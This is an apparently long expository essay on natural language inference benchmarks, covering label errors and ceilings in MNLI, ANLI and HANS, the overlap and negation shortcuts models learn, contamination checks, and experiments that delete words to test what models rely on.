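A model that scores 90% on an NLI test may have answered a tenth of the items incorrectly, or it may have answered every item correctly and lost points because a tenth of the labels were wrong. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of the label ceiling, the highest score a perfect reader could get given the wrong or disputed labels. That estimate depends on which labels count as wrong, because a good reader can disagree with a label for several reasons.

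Some labels are plainly wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives an example from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset. According to the source text, the British government and health service have set up a coronavirus isolation facility at Arrowe Park Hospital. The statement to be checked is nearly identical, yet its original label was "not supported". An LLM gave a probability of 0.99 that the statement was supported, and experts then corrected the label.

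An ambiguous item has more than one defensible answer because the text leaves something out. One ANLI premise describes *Henry V* as a 2012 British television film, and the hypothesis is that the film is seven years old this year. Williams and colleagues point out that the label could be contradiction or neutral, depending on the current year, the month of the first broadcast and the date when the worker wrote the hypothesis.

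Readers can also understand both sentences in the same way and still disagree about what follows. In an SNLI item, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports that, of 100 people asked, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. This item has no correct label if the correct label is whatever typical readers infer.

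### How VariErr NLI separates errors from variation

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from reasonable variation by having annotators review their own labels. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items on which earlier workers had disagreed. They could give an item several labels but had to explain each one in a sentence. At least a month later, each annotator read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation.

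One item has the premise that "they" made little effort to convert local people to Christianity or expand inland, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the hypothesis that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert local people. All four annotators chose contradiction. One of them also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest the speaker does not understand. That explanation seems to belong to another item. The annotator rejected it on review, so the entailment label counts as an error.

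In another, less clear item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price. One chose contradiction and later rejected their own explanation for it, but two of the other three annotators accepted that explanation. The contradiction label is therefore an error in the judgment of the annotator who chose it, but a reasonable alternative in the judgment of most of the others.

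The annotators gave 878 labels in the first round, counting each label once per item. The review found that 129 of these, about 15%, were errors. The remaining 749 average 1.5 labels per item, so carelessness explains only part of the disagreement. The 15% describes new labels on items chosen because they were disputed, so it is not an error rate for MNLI itself. The method can also miss errors, since an annotator may misread an item the same way twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to separate two further sources of disagreement, the difficulty of an item and lasting differences between annotators.

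Such errors are difficult to find automatically. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings of the explanations to rank the 878 labels from most to least doubtful. Of the top 100, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. A ranking based on the other annotators' judgements did about equally well, with 47.

### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose a share *e* of the labels in a three-label test is wrong, and a model gives the true answer to a share *a* of the items. The model gets credit when both its answer and the label are right, which happens on *a*(1 − *e*) of the items if model errors and label errors are independent. It also gets credit when its wrong answer matches a wrong label, which adds (1 − *a*)*e*/2 if its mistakes are spread evenly over the two wrong answers.

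- score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/2

With *e* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.95, the score is 0.855 + 0.0025, or 85.8%. The model misreads only one item in twenty but loses marks on one in seven. A perfect reader, with *a* = 1, scores 1 − *e*, or 90%, which is the label ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy behind a given score:

- *a* = (score − *e*/2) / (1 − 3*e*/2)

The weakest assumption is that the model's mistakes are independent of the labelling errors. The model would score 85% if all its mistakes were on correctly labelled items, but 95%, five points above the ceiling, if they were all on mislabelled items and matched the wrong labels.

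A score above 1 − *e* is therefore a warning sign. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and a model scores 94%. Correctly labelled items can contribute at most 90 percentage points, so the model must have matched the wrong label on at least 40% of the mislabelled items. Answering those items correctly would have lowered its score. The model may have learned the annotators' habits from training pairs written by the same people, or its training data may have included the test answers (contamination). The estimate of *e* may also be too high, which is worth checking first.

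Label errors can push a model's score well below its actual ability. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) rechecked two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. About 42.5% of the items in FOLIO's validation set had an error in the translation or the NLI label. Leading LLMs scored 11 to 23 points higher against the corrected answers.

### A hundred judgements per item

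The development and test labels in SNLI and MNLI come from a majority of five judgements, which is too few to be reliable when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of all readers would choose entailment and 45% neutral, a group of five would have a neutral majority about 41% of the time. With 100 readers, this falls to about 13%.

To build ChaosNLI, Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 new judgements for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items, along with items from αNLI. They used only those SNLI and MNLI items on which just three of the five original judgements had agreed. They screened workers with easy items, kept mixing such items into the main task, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%.

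The new majority label differed from the original on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For example, the original SNLI label is entailment for the inference that a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new judges chose neutral. The rejudged MNLI items are much harder than MNLI as a whole, and the changed labels make up only about 5% of MNLI's matched development set. If all the other labels in that set are right, the ceiling is about 95%, so an encoder that scores 91% has only about four points left to gain.

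Madaan and colleagues used ChaosNLI to check whether the remaining errors of Llama 3.1 405B on MNLI were really errors. They read 40 of its wrong answers and found that all 40 items were open to interpretation. In one, the premise says the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis says the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. MNLI's label is neutral, but Llama chose entailment, and so did 66 of the 100 judges. In another, the premise says that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis calls annexing Cuba a great idea. Llama chose neutral, but 69 of the judges chose MNLI's label, contradiction, which suggests that Llama's answer was the worse one even though the item is open to interpretation.

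The inspection is suggestive, but it has no comparison group. Madaan and colleagues note that some of the items where Llama matched the label were doubtful too, but they don't count them, so it is unclear how much more common doubtful items are among the errors. The sample is also small. Even if 7% of Llama's errors were clear mistakes, a random sample of 40 would contain none about one time in twenty.

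Nie, Zhou and Bansal also rescored six base models on the ChaosNLI items using the new majority labels. The table gives scores on the MNLI items for four of these models and for a RoBERTa they had trained on SNLI and MNLI. The last row gives the score for the majority answer of a separate group of 100 people on a sample of 200 items.

| Reader | Original MNLI labels | Majority of 100 judges |
|---|---|---|
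| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Another 100 people | 66% | 86% |

The largest Llama appears to be almost level with the pooled judgement of 100 people when both are scored against the original labels, but it is 16 points behind when the better labels are used. The gap looked small because the original labels kept people's scores low. A model can reach the highest score that a badly labelled test allows while still making many mistakes that people don't make.

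RoBERTa is the only system in the table that scored lower on the new labels than on the original ones, probably because it had learned some of the original annotators' labeling habits in training.

The table also shows how far the independence assumption can fail. If the new majority labels are taken as correct, the formula predicts that Llama 3.1 405B would score about 52% on the original labels, but it scored 64%. The model's mistakes must be concentrated on the items whose labels changed, which were hard for the original annotators too. Both studies found that accuracy falls as people's judgements become more evenly split. In the 2020 study, it fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

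### Comparing probabilities with people's answers

When readers are evenly split, it is questionable whether a model should have to pick the majority label at all. ChaosNLI offers another way to score it, by comparing the probabilities it gives the three labels with the proportions of people who chose them. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let *p* be people's proportion for a label, *q* the model's probability for it, and *m* the average of the two. The sums run over the labels:

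- divergence = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

The result is zero when the two sets of proportions are identical, and it doesn't matter which set comes first.

Suppose that people split 50–50 between entailment and neutral, while a model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3. With natural logarithms:

- people's sum: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087
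- model's sum: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116
- divergence: (0.087 + 0.116)/2 = 0.102

Nie, Zhou and Bansal report the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.32 here. If the official label were entailment, this model would get full credit under ordinary accuracy, even though it is far more certain than people are.

On the MNLI items, the average distance between two separate groups of 100 people was 0.07. The nine fine-tuned models in the 2020 study were at a distance of 0.31 to 0.32 from people, and a baseline that gives every label a probability of one third was at 0.30. Madaan and colleagues found that Llama and Mistral models did better than this baseline, and that larger models came closer to people than smaller ones. All of these models were still much further from people than the two groups of people were from each other.

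A large distance between a model's probabilities and the split in readers' labels doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor at inference. Standard training on NLI pairs gives the model one label per item and rewards it for being certain of that label. It doesn't reward probabilities that reflect how readers vary, which a model needs to match a 50–50 split.

### What "human level" means on HANS

Templates determine the labels in HANS, so nobody can mislabel an individual item by accident. But if a template's label is debatable, so is the label of each of its 1,000 items, which make up 3.3% of the test.

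McCoy and colleagues measured human accuracy on part of HANS. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, and three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. Each crowdworker judged 57 items and ten easy controls, such as a sentence paired with its own negation. The 76% average covers only the 95 workers who got every control right, because the researchers excluded the 105 who missed any.

GPT-4's 90% on a sample of HANS is therefore above the crowdworkers' score but below the linguists' 97%. The crowdworkers' score mostly measures how well people read unusual sentences when they are paid little and spend about nine seconds on each. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin. Readers can make that mistake and still know the grammar. The linguists' score is a better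 estimate of the highest score the labels allow, though even 97% may be slightly low because linguists also make mistakes.

Comparing these figures directly with a model's score is also risky. The human averages cover 114 categories, one for each variant of a template, whereas a full HANS score weights the 30 templates equally, so constructions with many variants probably count for more in the human figures.

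Some HANS labels depend on a strict reading of entailment. HANS labels "Probably the artists saw the authors" as not entailing "The artists saw the authors", which is logically correct. But the everyday NLI standard requires only that the hypothesis is most likely true, and "probably" means almost exactly that. Similarly, "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not guarantee that the lawyer did, but many readers would believe the tourists. A model that applied the everyday standard to both templates could lose up to 6.7 points on HANS even if it understood every sentence.

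A model that always reads strictly would get these HANS items right but ANLI's item about Greg wrong, because there "some" counts as "not all". Unless the prompt explains which standard applies, no single way of reading will get a model the highest score the labels allow on both tests.

### How reliable ANLI's labels are

For ANLI, the published evidence comes from checkers' votes and expert opinions. In the original ANLI paper, Nie and colleagues report that checkers agreed with the writer's label 86.1% of the time in round 1, 84.6% in round 2 and 83.9% in round 3. Agreement was 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MNLI, so ANLI's labels look about as reliable. But the ANLI test set includes only items whose labels checkers had confirmed, which accounts for some of the agreement.

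The figures also imply that many items were accepted even though the first two checkers disagreed. For each test item, at least one of the two agreed with the writer, so average agreement of 83.9% in round 3 means that they split on about 32% of the items. The shares for rounds 1 and 2 are about 28% and 31%. Calculating from Fleiss' kappa, which the paper also reports, gives the same shares.

Experts found fewer problems. An expert who examined 500 development items from each round for Nie and colleagues flagged 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable. In Williams and colleagues' later study of all 3,200 development items, a linguist disagreed with about 3% of the labels and considered about another 3% ambiguous. One disputed item pairs a premise about using a pole or broom to play limbo with the hypothesis "limbo is a type of dance". It is labelled neutral, although most people who know what limbo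 is would accept the hypothesis.

These rates could be too low. The linguist's main job was to identify what made each given label correct, which may have made doubtful labels seem more reasonable. We also can't tell from one person's judgement how much readers would disagree. Items with debatable plausibility were about three times as common in round 3 as in round 1, so the highest achievable score may be lower in round 3 than in the other rounds.

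ChaosNLI suggests a more pessimistic estimate. When its judges reconsidered disputed items, 25% of the SNLI labels and 32% of the MNLI labels changed. If labels changed at the same rates on the ANLI items where the first two checkers disagreed, 7–10% of all ANLI labels would change. This estimate is probably too high, because the label had three of four votes on those items, compared with three of five in ChaosNLI.

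| Assumption about ANLI | Labels counted as wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Only the labels the linguist disagreed with are wrong | about 3% | about 97% |
| The ambiguous items are lost too | about 6% | about 94% |
| Split items change as often as in ChaosNLI | 7–10% | 90–93% |

The best published average, Grok 4.7's 77.9%, is at least 12 points below all of these ceilings. By the formula, it corresponds to a true accuracy of about 80% if 3% of the labels are wrong and 86% if 10% are, assuming independent errors. For 77.9% to be the ceiling, 22% of the labels would have to be wrong, several times the share the experts found. Round 3 scores are in the sixties, and a ceiling that low would require about a third of that round's labels to be wrong.

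Published scores are therefore probably well short of ANLI's ceiling, but the evidence isn't enough to locate that ceiling. The expert reviews cover the development sets, while most scores come from the test sets. Nobody seems to have collected 100 judgements per item for ANLI or measured how well new readers do on its test items. Without that data, a model that scores in the low nineties could be close to perfect or could still be making real mistakes on several percent of the items.

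## Whether a high score shows that the shortcut is gone

When a model does well on a challenge set, it is natural to conclude that it no longer uses the shortcut. The argument has three premises:

1. A model that uses the shortcut fails this test.
2. This model passes the test.
3. Nothing else, such as training on similar items, accounts for the pass.

Therefore, this model does not use the shortcut.

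The first premise is a prediction about models that treat the test items like any other text, so it can have exceptions. A model could follow the overlap rule on everyday sentences and still have learned to treat HANS's short sentences about lawyers and senators differently. The third premise is needed to exclude such cases.

The prediction has held up well for encoders trained on MNLI, even on sentences that people wrote. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) tested such encoders on all of SNLI. When every hypothesis word occurred in the premise, BERT got 99.7% of the entailed pairs right but only 13.3% of the others. RoBERTa got 99.7% and 17.6%. The encoders therefore do not fail on HANS just because its sentences are generated from templates.

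### What a pass rules out

A model that followed only the overlap rule would score 0% on the non-entailed half of HANS, so a good score on both halves shows that the model did not use the rule alone. A model that follows the rule on a share *u* of the non-entailed items gets all of those wrong, so its score on that half cannot exceed 1 − *u*. A score of 95% therefore means that the model followed the rule on at most 5% of those items. GPT-4 scored 73.5% on the non-entailed subsequence items, so it could have followed the rule on up to 26.5% of them.

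A model can also raise its score on the non-entailed half just by answering "entailment" less often. Rajaee's group tested several debiasing methods, which train a model to rely less on cues. One of them, product of experts, pairs the encoder during training with a small, weak model, so that the encoder gains little from learning what the weak model already predicts. This method raised BERT's score from 29.3% to 62.2% on the non-entailed half of HANS but lowered it from 98.5% to 71.6% on the entailed half, so the overall score rose by only three points.

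HANS also covers only one end of the overlap scale. Rajaee and colleagues sorted the SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise and got these results for the ordinary BERT.

| Hypothesis words found in the premise | Entailed pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| all | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% or more, but not all | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40% to 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
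| 20% to 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| under 20%, but not zero | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| none | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The bias towards "entailment" almost disappears as soon as one or two words differ. At low overlap, BERT has the opposite bias and misses nearly half of the true entailments. Some of that gap may reflect real difficulty, since the model has to match different words for the same thing. One hypothesis, for example, describes young people playing poker at a table as "youthful human beings" gathered around "a flat surface". But none of the debiasing methods that raised HANS scores narrowed the gap at low overlap. A developer who looked only at HANS would conclude that the overlap shortcut was weakening, even though the bias at low overlap remained.

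A model may retain information about a cue even when its answers no longer follow the cue. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on BERT's internal representation of each sentence pair to predict whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. Guessing would score 50% on this data.

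| Version of BERT | Non-entailed overlap items in HANS | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| pretrained only | – | 77.4% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 38.9% | 88.8% |
| best debiasing method for these items | 75.3% | 93.6% |

In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, the debiased model did much better on HANS, yet the overlap cue was easier to extract from it with a probe. They found the same trend for the subsequence rule and for negation words. They call the result counter-intuitive, but a plausible explanation is that a model has to detect overlapping pairs in order to handle them differently. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it to choose "entailment". The finding shows that a model can score better on HANS while still encoding the cue, but it doesn't rule out that the model has stopped following the cue.

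### Training on the test's templates

In the original HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues showed that a model can easily learn to pass HANS. They retrained their four systems on MNLI plus 30,000 new items from the 30 HANS templates, which equaled about 8% of MNLI's training data and included no item from HANS. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. ESIM scored at least 99% on every part. Even DA, which has no information about word order, got every non-entailed constituent item right, because a word such as "unless" or "or" is enough to determine the answer. It scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap items, where word order matters.

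A perfect score after this training could mean that BERT had learned how grammar affects entailment, or only that it had learned the 30 templates. To find out which, McCoy's group ran the training five more times, each time withholding a different six templates and then testing the model on them. Across all 30 withheld templates, BERT averaged 64%, compared with 55% without any HANS-like training. Its average rose from 12% to 56% on non-entailed templates but fell from 97% to 73% on entailed ones.

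Results differ greatly between individual constructions, which the averages don't show. The first column of figures below comes from BERT trained on MNLI alone, and the other two come from the runs that withheld the template in question.

| Construction | Not entailed, MNLI only | Not entailed, withheld | Entailed, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 25% | 97% | 100% |
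| Relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 18% | 84% | 100% |
| Adverb ("Probably" / "Certainly") | 8% | 84% | 96% |
| Clause after a verb ("said that" / "remembered that") | 22% | 98% | 43% |
| Clause after a conjunction ("Unless the senators ran" / "Because the banker ran") | 50% | 100% | 3% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 0% | 0% |

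The first three rows are real successes. BERT was trained on no HANS-like items that begin with an adverb, but it mostly accepted the clause after "certainly" and rejected the clause after "probably". It must have learned the difference between the two words elsewhere, and the HANS-like training taught it to use that difference.

Success on one label can mislead, as the row for clauses after a conjunction shows. BERT rejected every clause after words like "unless", which would look like perfect transfer if the entailed items were missing. But it also rejected nearly every clause after words like "because", where the clause is entailed, so it had not learned to tell the two groups apart. BERT's 100% on withheld subject-object swaps is harder to interpret because that template has no entailed counterpart.

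When McCoy's group withheld entailed passives from the training data but kept non-entailed ones, BERT labelled every entailed passive in the test as non-entailment. In a separate run without the non-entailed passives, it labelled all of those as entailment. The group suggest that in the first case BERT learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. If so, training against one shortcut had given BERT another, which would not have shown up with the full set of templates.

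The group also tried an outside test in which the words of a comparison change places. In one item, the premise is that a cat is not more nasty than a dog, and the hypothesis is that the dog is not more nasty than the cat. This set has a different vocabulary from HANS, which has no comparatives. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on short non-entailed items from 28% to 73%, and on long ones from 26% to 33%. BERT still answered "entailment" on every entailed item, so it had not just become more reluctant to give that answer. The gain on short items suggests that BERT learned something beyond the templates. How much is uncertain, because each figure comes from one model, and retraining BERT on the same data can change its scores on this kind of item a great deal.

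Training can also lower a HANS score. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned the LLM Llama 2 7B to label MNLI pairs. They trained a second copy to write new pairs in MNLI's style and used these to train the first copy further. When they selected the new pairs so that every entailed hypothesis consisted entirely of words from the premise and no other hypothesis did, accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap items fell towards zero.

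Unselected synthetic pairs had no such consistent effect, perhaps because they strengthened the shortcut only slightly. By Zhang and Pavlick's counts, the overlap rule was right on about 92% of the pairs with full overlap in the synthetic data, compared with 90% in MNLI.

HANS and the code that generates it are public, so a developer can generate any number of new examples to train on. For an encoder known to have trained only on MNLI, a high HANS score would be good evidence that it does not rely on the overlap rule. The same score is weaker evidence for an LLM with undisclosed training data, because nobody outside the company can rule out that it was trained on examples built from the HANS templates.

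### Text the model has already seen

A model may also pass because its training data contained the test items. Researchers usually look for such contamination by searching the training text for pieces of the test. Madaan and colleagues did this for the two models they had trained from scratch. For each test item, they calculated the share of its tokens that belong to a run of eight tokens also found in the training data. They then chose a threshold and counted every item above it as contaminated.

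Overlap alone does not show that the model benefited, so Madaan's group calculated the estimated performance gain, which is the model's accuracy on the whole test minus its accuracy on the items that count as clean. Suppose a model scores 82% on 1,000 items, of which 600 are clean. If it scores 80% on the clean items, it must have scored 85% on the other 400, and the estimated gain is two percentage points.

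They found almost no gain for either model. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI overlapped with the training data at low thresholds, but accuracy on the clean items was about the same. This is probably because the premises came from public texts. A model that has read a photo caption or a government report may still not have seen the hypothesis that a worker wrote about it, or the label.

ANLI is harder to assess because almost every item shares at least one eight-token run with the training data, so very few clean items remain at the lowest threshold. The estimated gain rose sharply at that threshold, then fluctuated as the threshold changed. With only 30 clean items, for example, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about nine points. Madaan's group reasonably treat the apparent gain as an artefact of the small sample.

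For HANS, they found hardly any overlap, but many HANS sentences have only five or six words and so can't contain the eight-word runs used in the search. The search also could not detect new items generated from the same templates. The smaller model ended at chance on HANS, MNLI and SNLI, so it had no high scores there for contamination to explain. The results are useful evidence about the larger model, but they don't apply to LLMs trained on other data.

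### Cues left in the test

A test that defeats one shortcut may leave another open. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (*Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, 2021) trained classifiers on just one sentence of each pair in ten datasets, including several whose makers had tried to prevent models from guessing the label this way. On the newer datasets, the classifiers averaged 19 points above the score for always choosing the most frequent label, and they were 8 points above it even on the dataset where their advantage was smallest.

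On the full ANLI dataset, a RoBERTa model scored 48.2% when given only the hypothesis and 54.0% when given both sentences. Other researchers had rebuilt SNLI and MNLI to remove cues in the hypothesis, but hypothesis-only accuracy was still 30 points above the baseline on the rebuilt SNLI and 21 points above it on the rebuilt MNLI. Saxon and colleagues suggest that the rebuilding removed the original cues but introduced new ones.

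Some cues don't depend on particular words. XNLI consists of MNLI-style items translated from English into 14 other languages. A multilingual model trained on English hypotheses alone scored 55% on it, almost 22 points above chance. The model could not have matched English words such as "nobody", so it must have picked up patterns in what the workers chose to write about. Deleting suspicious words from a dataset would leave those patterns in place.

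Similar scores do not prove that a full model, which sees both sentences, relies on the same cues as a hypothesis-only model. On ANLI's third round, the full model scored 49.8% and the hypothesis-only model 48.1%. But on about a fifth of the items, the hypothesis-only model was right and the full model was wrong, so the full model was evidently doing something different.

The hard part of SNLI still contains another kind of cue, the overlap between premise and hypothesis. *Don't Learn, Ground* describes a crude test that ranks the hypotheses for a premise by how many words and phrases they share with it. The test labels the closest one entailment, the most distant one contradiction and the one in between neutral. It got 39.1% right on a sample of easy items and 44.6% on a sample of hard ones. With fewer than 300 hypotheses in each sample, the difference between the two could be due to chance.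 But 44.6% is clearly above the one third expected from guessing, so filtering out the hypothesis cues did not remove the overlap cue.

The same study shows that a model can do well on the hard sample, which tests for hypothesis cues, and still be vulnerable to overlap. A RoBERTa model trained on NLI data scored 83.1% on the hard sample. On 200 new pairs such as "The girl who greets the dog laughs" and "The dog laughs", half of them entailed, it scored 65.5%, where guessing would get 50%.

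### What models keep when words go missing

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted words that a reader would need and measured how well a model still performed. Without its nouns, the SNLI hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" becomes "A is not taking for any of her". A reader can get little meaning from this, but it still contains "not", the cue for contradiction. In earlier experiments of this kind, people found many of the damaged items difficult or impossible to label.

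To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

- retention = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (original score − chance)

A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored 87.8% on the original items and 72.8% with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3% with three labels, so its retention, the share of above-chance accuracy it kept, is 39.5/54.5, or 72%. When an LLM gave a score to each possible answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first corrected for its bias toward particular answers by subtracting each answer's average score over all items.

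| System | MNLI without nouns | ANLI without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43% | 38% |

Every system that answers directly kept 36–72% of its MNLI performance but only 14–29% of its ANLI performance. The two OLMo models had the same training data and kept similar shares, although the larger one scored ten points higher on intact ANLI. How much performance a system keeps thus seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model's size or ability.

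Grok 4.7 is the exception. Its retention figures of 43% and 38% on the two datasets both correspond to about 50% accuracy without nouns, so the gap between them mostly reflects its lower score on intact MNLI. Results from one model, tested on a small sample and without the correction for a favoured answer, aren't enough to tell whether reasoning models in general avoid the pattern.

ANLI items may depend more on exact details than MNLI items do, so the contrast between the datasets does not prove that MNLI's cues are responsible. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed only the numbers, the open LLMs kept 96–98% of their MNLI performance but 65–71% of their ANLI performance. Background knowledge can also make up for missing text. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question set, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without seeing any evidence, although the researchers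 found no useful cues in the questions' wording.

Memorisation is a third possibility. MNLI is old and widely copied, so a model might recognise a damaged item and recall its label. To check this for the OLMo models, the researchers searched a public collection of training text, though it was from the previous version of OLMo. It contained 21% of MNLI's premises and over 70% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, the opposite of what we would expect if the models had memorised the text. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared in the collection.

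They then checked whether items with familiar premises survived damage better than other items. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a difference that would be unlikely by chance in any single comparison, but about four such results would be expected by chance across all 80. The differences went in both directions and averaged close to zero. The search for familiar premises would miss paraphrased copies, and the training data of the hosted models are not public.

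The evidence for shortcuts comes from splitting the MNLI items by whether a hypothesis-only classifier labels them correctly. The items it gets right have useful cues, so if models fall back on cues when the text is damaged, they should lose less on those items. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on them than on the others when the nouns were removed, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled, and 18.1 points less when the premise was deleted. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern.

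When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, the pattern reversed, and these three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the items with cues. Only this deletion removes function words, including "not" and "never". The hypothesis about the sticks would become "woman is taking money sticks". The reversal shows that items with cues are not simply easier to label whichever words are deleted. It is weaker evidence that models treat "not" as a shortcut, because deleting "not" also changes the sentence's meaning, so a careful reader would give a different answer too.

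The hosted models did not show the pattern on MNLI. When the nouns were missing, GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on items with cues than on items without them. These results are therefore compatible with memorisation, or with cues that a simple word-based classifier cannot detect, such as overlap.

### The same experiment on unseen items

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia articles and current-events pages written after 1 September 2026. Two LLMs that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses in two styles. For the first, they followed MNLI's instructions and were given examples from it. For the second, they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

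Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which every label matched the intended one. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written without the best-known cues, and 52 that pair sentences from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles. A classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on those written without the cues, so the attempt to avoid cues largely worked. In the table, "MNLI" and "without" refer to these two groups.

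| Model | Intact accuracy: MNLI / without | Retention, no nouns: MNLI / without | Retention, nouns and verbs only: MNLI / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% / 97.3% | 72% / 47% | 49% / 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% / 98.0% | 75% / 57% | 50% / 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% / 94.6% | 73% / 54% | 59% / 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% / 98.0% | 54% / 45% | 50% / 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% / 94.6% | 60% / 51% | 56% / 69% |
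| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% / 96.6% | 53% / 49% | 46% / 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% / 93.2% | 52% / 37% | 42% / 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% / 93.9% | 50% / 42% | – |

With nouns removed, all eight LLMs kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested this way kept less of it on those items. Among the MNLI-style items, every model also lost 11 to 28 points less on those that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve, and chance could explain the difference for only one of the eight. Grok and the hosted models showed this effect too, although they had not shown it on MNLI. None of the models can have memorised these items, so they can evidently use the cues.

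When no words were removed, the models scored between 93% and 98% on the items written without the best-known cues, only one to five points lower than on the MNLI-style items. They can therefore draw these inferences without the cues they use when words are missing. Treating "not" as evidence may be the best guess available when a sentence has no nouns, and a model that does so doesn't necessarily rely on "not" when the sentence is complete.

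The new items are probably easier than most NLI data, since LLMs wrote the hypotheses and the researchers discarded every pair that a volunteer flagged or labelled differently. Most items had a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The hypotheses without cues are also longer, which could explain part of the difference in retention. Each model answered only one prompt per task. These weaknesses affect the exact percentages more than the direction of the results, which was the same for all models.

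A more important limit is that the cues are mostly absent from the second group rather than misleading. A model can draw an inference correctly when no cue is present and still give the wrong answer when a cue points to the wrong label. Testing for this failure requires items whose cue conflicts with the correct label, such as those in the non-entailed half of HANS.

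## Whether avoiding known shortcuts amounts to robustness

A model that no longer relies on word overlap and negation as shortcuts can still be unreliable in other ways. Researchers use "robustness" for at least four properties, each involving a different kind of change between inputs. Suppose a model correctly labels "The judge paid the actor" as entailing "The actor received money".

| What changes | Example | What a robust model does | Older tests that sample it |
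|---|---|---|---|
| the wording | The premise becomes "The actor was paid by the judge." | keeps the label | distraction and noise stress tests |
| the meaning | The premise becomes "The actor paid the judge." | changes the label | HANS; antonymy and numerical stress tests |
| the kind of text | The payment comes up in a court transcript. | stays as accurate as before | ANLI; HANS to some extent |
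| the effort to cause a mistake | Someone keeps rewriting the pair until the model slips. | makes few mistakes for anyone to find | ANLI, for BERT and RoBERTa only |

A model can be stable under rewording but insensitive to changes in meaning, or the reverse. For example, a model that always answers "neutral" gives the same label even when the meaning changes. One that drops the "entailment" label whenever a word changes will do so even when the new wording means the same thing.

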